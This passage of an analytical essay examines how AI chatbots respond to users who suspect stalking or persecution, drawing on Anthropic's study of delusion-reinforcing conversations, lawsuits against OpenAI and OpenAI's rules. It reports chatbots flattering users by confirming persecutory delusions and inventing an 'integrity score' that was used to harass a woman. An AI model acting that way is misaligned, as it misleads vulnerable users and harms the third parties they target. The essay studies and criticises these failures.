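In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million ordinary Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, a category that covers replies that confirm delusional beliefs or present invented information as fact. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

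One group of the severe cases involved stories of persecution. Across 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated social media activity, technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot by relatives, colleagues or government agencies. It used phrases like "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain", and rarely or inconsistently questioned whether the story was plausible. Users asked "am I crazy?" and then built further suspicions on the answer.

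Sharma and colleagues don't give a separate rate for persecution stories. If their classifier was accurate, Claude endorsed one in this severe way in at most 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. But most of the 1.5 million had nothing to do with persecution, and around 40% were about software. We would like to know how often Claude endorsed a persecution story when a user told one, but for that we would need to know how many users did.

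The risk is higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion, although this includes users who relied on Claude to make moral judgements or write their messages for them. Other people's thoughts and motives, which Dana is asking about, were the most common subject of distorted beliefs about reality.

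These figures are also hard to interpret because the classifier saw only the conversation, so it had the same one-sided account as the assistant it was judging. Some of the users who seemed to have a delusion about a former partner may really have had a stalker. Claude wasn't justified in saying "100% certain" on the basis of one person's account, though what it said may have been true.

Some users acted on their new beliefs. They sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or moved away, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion were rated positively more often than average. A company that trained its assistant to please Dana in the short term could therefore unintentionally make this problem worse.

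According to Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, the support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but they include only people who came forward or whose doctor noted a possible problem.

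Nobody can turn such counts into a rate or be sure what the chatbot contributed. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis, and the existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause. They add that finding out how common these harms are would take long-term studies of whole populations.

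### Suzanne Adams and her son

In early August 2025, Suzanne Adams, 83, died at the home in Greenwich, Connecticut, that she shared with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. Police said he beat and strangled her and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

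Part of what the lawsuit describes is public, because Soelberg posted hours of videos in which he scrolled through his chats. The videos show ChatGPT telling him that he wasn't mentally ill and affirming his suspicion that people were conspiring against him. Collins and colleagues also report that it affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother.

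The estate also alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions, directed them at his mother and never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. It alleges that OpenAI designed the product to be sycophantic and rushed its safety tests. In a statement, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it didn't address the merits of the claims. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the complete chats.

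Soelberg's own estate has brought a second lawsuit, which treats him as a victim too. According to Courthouse News, its complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him, in a delusional world he "was more than ready to believe". The other complaint also describes him as already unstable when he encountered GPT-4o.

Neither case had led to a finding about ChatGPT's role as of the most recent orders, which were procedural. A San Francisco judge coordinated the mother's case with similar ones against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*) and put them on hold until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the son's case to go ahead separately (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit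 over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

We have good evidence that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's delusions about his mother, but we don't know whether he would have killed her anyway. Even so, the case shows how much an assistant's answer can matter to someone in Lee's position. The complaint says that Adams never used ChatGPT and didn't know it was telling her son she was a threat. If that is right, she had no chance to correct what it said or take precautions.

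The case also shows why an assistant shouldn't consider each suspicion by itself. A mother might well keep an eye on a troubled son, so his belief that she was monitoring him could have seemed reasonable on its own. It seems less reasonable alongside his suspicions about poisoned car vents and a spying printer.

### Between agreeing and arguing

Clinicians are cautious about simply telling someone like Soelberg that he is wrong, even if agreeing with him is dangerous. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and says that it is inappropriate to collude with a delusion. Moore and colleagues write that, on some psychological accounts of psychosis, an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion when other people accept it uncritically instead of testing it against reality, as friends normally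 would.

The advice to combine support with gentle confrontation is close to the "respectful skepticism" that Fein and Vossekuil recommend to investigators, but it comes from therapy. A therapist sees the patient repeatedly, may be able to speak to the family, and usually has some reason to think the patient is ill. An assistant often has no such reason, so factual questions, such as who else knew the address, are safer than confrontation.

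There is some encouraging evidence that chatbots can reduce unfounded beliefs by arguing with people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), whom Cheng and colleagues cite, reported that dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But conspiracy theories usually concern public events, about which a model has a lot of information. Its only information about Lee comes from Dana, so it has no facts with which to refute the suspicion. Many people who believe a conspiracy theory also aren't deluded, so they may be more open to evidence than someone with a persecutory delusion.

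The experiments on quarrels also tell us something about doubt. People who got critical replies ended up less sure of themselves than people who got agreeable ones, so criticism can't have provoked enough defiance to cancel out the difference. The finding that tone didn't matter suggests that an assistant can disagree with someone warmly without weakening the message. (Training a model to be warm is another matter, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that it made models less accurate.)

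But the participants who heard criticism were also less keen to return. Dana might move to a more agreeable chatbot if deluded, or stop asking for help if a victim. Someone who thinks everybody is part of the plot could decide that the assistant has joined it. That seems most likely when an assistant suddenly starts disagreeing after months of agreement, which may be why it was a good idea for GPT-5.2 to apologize for its earlier replies in the test by Nicholls and colleagues.

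Constant doubt would have a downside even if Dana stayed and listened. Chandra and colleagues didn't simulate a chatbot that always disagrees, but we can use their numbers to work out its effect. Suppose it reports only true facts but always looks for one that counts against whatever Dana has just said. Dana's belief that Lee is a threat then tends to drift towards about 29% if Lee is harmless and about 71% if Lee is dangerous.

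A chatbot that always disagrees would rarely cause a spiral, but it would also keep Dana from becoming sure of something true. If Lee were dangerous, it would keep finding reassuring facts, and Dana might go on hesitating when it was time to leave. An impartial chatbot would usually have made Dana nearly certain of the truth after 100 rounds, whether or not Lee was dangerous.

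## Which kinds of help protect the user and which can harm the person suspected

An assistant often can't tell whether Dana is right about Lee. To avoid having to decide, it could sort Dana's requests by how they would affect Lee, help freely with those that protect Dana and do little harm to anyone else, and be careful with the rest. Two American court cases show the kind of damage this might prevent.

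### Jane Doe and the 26% score

In April 2026, a San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over the clinical-style reports mentioned earlier, which her former boyfriend sent to her family, friends and clients. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o wrote dozens of them, based entirely on his side of the story. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another named a clinical citation style that doesn't exist. Doe had urged him to see a mental health professional, and one report called her attempts to get him help "weaponized concern".

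According to the complaint, OpenAI had several warnings about him. In August 2025 its automated system flagged his account for activity involving mass casualty weapons. The company closed the account and rejected his appeal, then apologised and restored it the next day. He soon emailed OpenAI a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. On 13 November Doe wrote to the company herself, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", explained how he was using ChatGPT and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

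Over the next two months he left her threatening voicemails and sent a text that read, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. In April it ordered his release because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

All of this is Doe's account. She hasn't seen the man's chats, so her lawyers worked from the reports, his emails and what he told her about his conversations.

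In her emergency request, *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe asked the court to cut off his access to every OpenAI product and make the company check that he hadn't opened new accounts. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her legal team the chat logs and to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order didn't settle whether ChatGPT had fed his delusions or whether OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

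If the complaint is accurate, GPT-4o could have done better without knowing whether the woman or her former boyfriend was telling the truth. Nobody can measure her integrity from his description of her, so the assistant could have declined to score her and still talked to him about the breakup.

OpenAI didn't have to take Doe's word either. Unlike an assistant that hears about Lee, the company could compare Doe's report with the man's chats, its own earlier ban and the emails he had sent. Banning people as soon as somebody complains would help abusers silence their victims, as happens with false reports on social media. If Doe was wrong, reviewing the account first would have intruded on the man's privacy but done him little other harm.

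Doe could complain only because the man had sent her the reports. Otherwise, she might have known as little about his chats as Suzanne Adams apparently knew about her son's.

Bloomberg Government reports that Doe also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. One advantage of this rule is that an assistant could follow it without deciding who is lying. It would need careful limits, though, so that a victim could still ask whether checking someone's phone every night is a form of control. That question is about conduct and doesn't require a diagnosis.

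### Brett Dadig and some ordinary advice

In the other case, Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026) describes how he harassed 11 women from at least five states, many of whom he was romantically interested in. He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

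ChatGPT's part in this is much less certain. The indictment alleges that Dadig treated it as his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to keep making the podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women (Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*). But the claim that it encouraged him comes from Dadig himself, as Ward explains in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. Prosecutors didn't accuse OpenAI of any wrongdoing, according to FindLaw. Dadig's lawyer told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and was severely ill when he committed the crimes. TribLive reports that Dadig went into hospital three times that autumn.

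If Dadig's claim is true, an assistant told him, a lonely podcaster, to ignore his critics and go to the gym. That advice would be fine for almost anyone, but it was terrible for Dadig because some of the critics were his victims, most of whom he met at gyms. An assistant therefore has to consider both the type of request and what the user has already told it, such as that several gyms have banned him.

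It isn't clear how much Dadig told ChatGPT. In a clip that WPXI quotes, he calls himself a "positive, happy-go-lucky guy" and says chaos keeps finding him. Two women had protection orders against him, but someone who had heard only that description would be unlikely to guess it.

### Sorting Dana's requests

The requests below run roughly from the least dangerous for Lee to the most.

| Help | If Lee is a threat | If Lee is harmless | Safer form |
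|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, incident log or helpline number | Dana is harder to reach and has a record to show people | Lee loses almost nothing, though a deluded Dana may become more frightened | Steps that Dana can stop later, and a log of events without theories |
| Court petition | Dana may get an order that police can enforce | Lee has to answer a false claim and may be under a temporary order meanwhile | Dana's own facts, including those that help Lee |
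| Private warning to people Dana trusts | They stop giving Lee information | A few people may think worse of Lee | A request to keep Dana's address private, with no accusation |
| Public post or letter to Lee's employer | Others may learn to avoid Lee, but Lee may retaliate | Lee may lose a job and friends | A report to the police or the platform |
| Lee's address | Dana can avoid the area or serve court papers | A deluded or abusive Dana can go there | A lawyer, court or police officer uses the address for Dana |
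| Covert monitoring of Lee | Dana may get some warning | A former partner is spying on Lee | Dana secures Dana's own accounts and saves what Lee sends |

A court petition can do more damage than a private warning, but it comes early in the table because a judge should hear from Lee before making a lasting order.

Both women's protection orders didn't keep Dadig away, but federal law set a minimum of 12 months in prison for each charge that involved violating one. An order can therefore make another visit a crime with a known penalty. The court will normally send Lee the petition, which may reveal Dana's address, so an assistant should tell Dana to ask the court about keeping the address confidential before filing anything.

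A private warning works best when it goes to people around Dana. A receptionist who knows not to reveal Dana's shifts is harder for Lee to trick. Dana could say, "Please don't tell anyone where I live or when I'm working." The request doesn't mention Lee, so it makes sense whether the danger is Lee, somebody else or nobody. The people around Lee can rarely protect Dana as directly. Alice Ruggles's killer had superiors with unusual power over him, and he killed her even after they warned him to leave her alone.

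One exception is when Lee is sending messages from a work account. Lee's employer can stop that, so Dana has a good reason to write to them. The letter should include the messages and ask the employer to stop them, but it doesn't need to describe Lee's personality.

### Dana's own phone and accounts

Help with technology can protect Dana without involving Lee, but the order of the steps matters. Domestic violence services usually advise people to think about safety and evidence before they change anything. If Lee installed a tracking app, deleting it may destroy evidence and alert Lee that Dana has found it. If Dana blocks Lee and deletes the messages, there may be none left to show a court. It is generally safer to save copies first and talk to an adviser from a device that Lee has never handled.

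A former partner who knows Dana's password might also be able to open the chat history and read the whole safety plan, including where Dana intends to go. An assistant should mention this risk when there is some reason to think Lee had access to Dana's phone or accounts. Most of the answers in the expert review that Chang and colleagues cite lacked this kind of warning.

It would be less sensible to tell every user that the person they suspect might be reading the conversation. If Dana has a persecutory delusion, a casual remark that Lee might be reading could become part of the delusion. The assistant can first ask whether Lee ever set up Dana's phone or shared an account with Dana. Dana can check whether they share a phone plan. A vague sense that the phone is behaving oddly is much weaker evidence, because phones often do.

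### When safe help does harm

A user can use an incident log to harm the person it describes. The man in Doe's case allegedly used long, official-looking documents to humiliate her, and an abusive Dana could humiliate Lee with a list of everything Lee has done wrong.

The assistant can make its help harder to misuse against Lee, the person suspected, by recording events and leaving out psychological judgments. "Card arrived on 3 May, postmarked in Leeds" is useful to a police officer and almost useless to someone who wants to embarrass Lee. The assistant has no basis for writing "Lee displays a pattern of obsessive fixation", which could embarrass Lee but would be almost useless to the police. An honest victim loses little from the plainer version, since police and courts may distrust a document that sounds like a psychologist's report but wasn't written by a psychologist.

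People can also use petitions to harass someone. Even if a judge throws one out, Lee may have to pay a lawyer, miss work and face Dana in court, and some abusers would count that as success. The court can penalise someone who lies or keeps filing, but it may not recognise the pattern until the third or fourth attempt. An assistant that remembers three failed petitions has good reason to ask what has changed before it helps with another. It shouldn't treat one failure as proof of dishonesty, since a genuine victim can easily lose for lack of evidence.

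Someone can also assemble a harmful document from harmless pieces. Dana might begin with a log, ask for a summary, ask for a more professional tone, and finally ask for an email to 20 of Lee's friends. Each request is a small change from the one before, so the assistant has to consider what effect the finished document will have. Here it can tell from the last request that the document could harm Lee, because a record for the police doesn't need to go to 20 friends.

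Even a safety plan can do harm by keeping a false fear alive. Suppose Dana changes the locks and Lee, who never meant to come, stays away. Dana can think the new locks kept Lee out, so the quiet week doesn't show that the fear was mistaken. Dana may then want cameras, and after that a different flat. It helps to set a date for reviewing the plan. Dana could take some precautions for a month, note what happens, and then go through the notes with a friend or an adviser. By then, someone with a real stalker will probably have more to report than someone who is mistaken.

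Another fair objection is that this scheme mostly protects Lee. Doe's case partly supports it, because locks and a log would not have stopped the man who was sending reports to her clients. She needed other people to restrain him. An assistant can't do that, and if it tried, it would sometimes restrain the wrong person. But it can and should quickly help Dana prepare a clear account and reach the people who have the power to act. Those people may still fail her, as OpenAI allegedly failed Doe. The scheme will leave some victims worse off because an assistant wouldn't act against the person they feared.

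### When a victim needs to know where someone lives

The request for Lee's address is the hardest to classify. After the court released the man in Doe's case, he allegedly threatened her again, so she had reason to want to know where he was. Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* reports that one of her lawyers said OpenAI could provide information about "his location and plans". An assistant that never helped anyone locate a former partner would treat her request as if it came from a stalker.

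Still, she may not have needed to see the information herself. The judge ordered OpenAI to give the chat logs to Doe's legal team, who could look for threats and work out what she needed to know. The same approach could work for many people who ask an assistant for an address. If Dana needs to serve court papers, a lawyer or a process server (someone whose job is to deliver them) can find Lee. If Dana wants to know whether a certain supermarket is safe to use, the name of Lee's district would be enough. If Lee is in prison, Dana can ask the authorities about getting notice before Lee's release.

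These alternatives are better than a simple yes or no because they are much less useful to Dana if Dana is abusive. A process server won't tell Dana which bedroom window is Lee's.

Refusing to find Lee's address protects nobody if Dana can get it from the first result of a web search. But people who have fled usually try to keep their address off the internet, and an assistant might find what Dana couldn't by combining information from a running app, a photograph of a street and a charity's list of volunteers. If Lee is hard to find, it is more likely that Lee is hiding, and the assistant could do more harm by succeeding.

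The safer route will be slow for some honest users because they have no lawyer, little money and a local court that takes weeks to respond. The assistant can shorten the delay by finding a free legal service and preparing the form, but can't eliminate it.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave and separate rules for how people may use them. Both are relevant to what ChatGPT should do for Dana.

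The rules described here come from the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026, before the October 2026 rewrite, so the exact wording may have changed. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant was to interpret requests "helpfully and respectfully, assuming positive intent", and to refuse only when a rule required it. There were limits on matters such as sensitive personal data, and the assistant was to assume good intentions only until there was evidence against them.

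OpenAI also discouraged questions whose only purpose is to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible in Dana's case, because asking "Are you planning to hurt Lee?" would insult Dana if the request was honest, and an abuser would just say no. Asking why Dana needs the address is more useful because the answer can change what help the assistant gives. If Dana says it's for court papers, the assistant can explain how to use a process server, and even if Dana is lying, that explains only how to have court papers delivered.

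The assistant also could not act against anyone on its own initiative. If a user was having trouble with a colleague or classmate, it could suggest what to say, but it could never message that person unasked. OpenAI ruled out vigilantism and whistleblowing by the model too. So if Dana writes that somebody is lingering outside the house, the assistant should tell Dana to call emergency services at once, but shouldn't place the call itself.

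There is a good argument for leaving that call to Dana, who can look through the window and see whether it is Lee or a man delivering a parcel. An assistant that called the police on its own judgement would also be easy to misuse, since an abusive Dana could get it to send them to Lee's address by describing an attack in progress there. But a person in real danger may be unable to speak or type. Phones in some places can send a silent alert or a text to the emergency services, and the assistant can at least explain how to do that.

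OpenAI allows itself to do more than it allows its models to do. In the same document, it says it monitors for misuse and, after a human review, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In *Our commitment to community safety*, it says it may also revoke the access of people who try to use its tools to plan violence. These are reasonable powers for a company that can read the account. But they depend on the reviewers' judgment, and Doe alleges that a human reviewer restored her stalker's access.

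OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit users from using the company's services for threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation, or to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" someone's private or sensitive information without permission. Users also may not use the services to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, or to predict, based solely on profiling or personal traits, that somebody will commit a crime. The rule on predicting crime clearly covers a user who suspects a passer-by because of the passer-by's ethnicity.

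The bans on harassment and profiling predate Doe's lawsuit. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list them among the changes, and the *Complaint* quotes nearly the same wording as in force in 2025. If Doe is right, the man broke these rules for months while OpenAI's model did most of the writing. Banning this conduct has limited value unless the model also declines to help with it.

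Some of the bans are too broad if read literally. They would forbid a victim's incident log, because it aggregates private information about the stalker without the stalker's permission. They would also forbid telling Dana that a break-in is alarming, because that evaluates Lee by Lee's behaviour. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to forbid either, so an assistant has to interpret the rules by their purpose. It should ask whether the information is going to someone who can protect Dana or to people who can only punish Lee.

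OpenAI's published rules are less clear about a single letter to Lee's employer. One truthful letter isn't obviously harassment, and the assistant is supposed to assume that Dana means well, so the rules might let it draft the letter after warning Dana of the risks. The case for declining rests on the balance of harms rather than on those rules.

### A reply to Dana

Suppose Dana shows the assistant the card, explains that Lee was never told about the move, says that the card is a threat, and asks for a letter to Lee's employer. The assistant could reply like this:

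> If Lee is nearby or you think Lee is on the way, call the emergency services now. The rest of this can wait. The message on the card doesn't tell me much either way, but Lee has an address you never gave out, and I can see why that frightened you. I can't tell how Lee got it or what Lee wants. I suggest keeping the card and envelope and taking photos of both. Was the card posted to your new address, or forwarded from the old one? You could also ask the few people who know where you live whether they told anyone, and ask them not to pass it on. Has Lee ever hurt you, threatened you or turned up uninvited? If so, I'd encourage you to talk to a domestic violence helpline, even if you're not sure this counts. I can find you the number and help you write a short, dated account for them or for the police. I don't want to write to Lee's employer, because I've only heard your side, it could cost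 Lee a job, and if Lee is dangerous it could make things worse for you. What were you hoping the letter would do? There may be a safer way to achieve that.

This reply doesn't call the card a threat or an innocent greeting. If Dana had fled from Lee, it would be useful. If Dana is abusive, it provides no address or accusation. If Dana is deluded, it doesn't confirm the delusion, and it asks a couple of questions that could turn up an ordinary explanation, such as an aunt who passed on the address.

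The reply is quite long for somebody who is frightened, and in a real conversation the assistant might do better to send the first half and wait. The refusal could also make an honest Dana feel accused. The sentence about hearing only one side is meant to prevent this, since it would be true of anybody who asked, but some people will take the refusal badly however the assistant words it.

The assistant should change its reply as soon as it learns new facts. If Dana says that Lee broke into Dana's last flat, the assistant should urge Dana to contact the police or a helpline today. If Dana says that Lee has never done anything frightening, but that the neighbours, the dentist and a newsreader are all helping Lee, the assistant should stop suggesting more precautions. It could ask how Dana has been sleeping and whether someone Dana trusts could come over. It still needs to ask what Dana intends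 to do about Lee.

### When the assistant can act

In an ordinary chat, nothing reaches Lee unless Dana sends it. Dana might write a furious letter at night, reread it in the morning and delete it. An agent connected to Dana's email could send the letter before Dana has time to reconsider.

According to its release notes, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, and it kept them in the October version. The agent and the user had to agree on what the agent could do, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. The agent had to stay within these limits even when going further seemed to be in the user's interest. Every task also needed an end time. "Save every message from Lee in a folder until the end of June" fits these rules well, but "Keep an eye on Lee" doesn't, because it has no end time and could mean anything from reading a public profile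 to guessing a password.

These limits mainly protect the user from surprises. Lee isn't a party to the agreement, and Dana could knowingly approve every step of a campaign against Lee. But OpenAI also told agents to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to non-users. That gives Lee some protection, since an email to an employer is hard to reverse once someone has read it.

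The November 2026 usage policies forbid people to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as employment, housing and the law, but they don't specify who must do the review. If Dana reads the letter and clicks "send", a human has reviewed it, but Dana is also the person who wants to send it. A review that protected Lee would have to involve somebody else, such as a court clerk, a police officer or a lawyer who can refuse to file a hopeless claim.

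Monitoring is the worst use of an agent in a case like this. A person who checks a former partner's profile eventually gets tired, but an agent can check every ten minutes for a year. If Lee is harmless, this is very close to stalking. Monitoring would probably also be bad for a deluded Dana, because every alert would be something new to interpret, and "Lee posted a photo of a train" could easily start to look like a message.

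An agent can do a lot to protect Dana within Dana's own accounts. It can list the devices signed in to Dana's email, find an old tablet that still shares Dana's location, and archive Lee's messages so that Dana doesn't have to see them but they remain available to a court. It should show Dana what it has found before it disconnects anything, because the change might alert Lee.

Dana can also arrange help in advance. Before collecting belongings from the old flat, Dana could tell the agent to text a sister if Dana hasn't checked in by nine o'clock. The agent then contacts only someone Dana has chosen, and only on terms Dana has agreed to. If Dana just forgot to check in, the sister gets an unnecessary text and Lee never hears about it.
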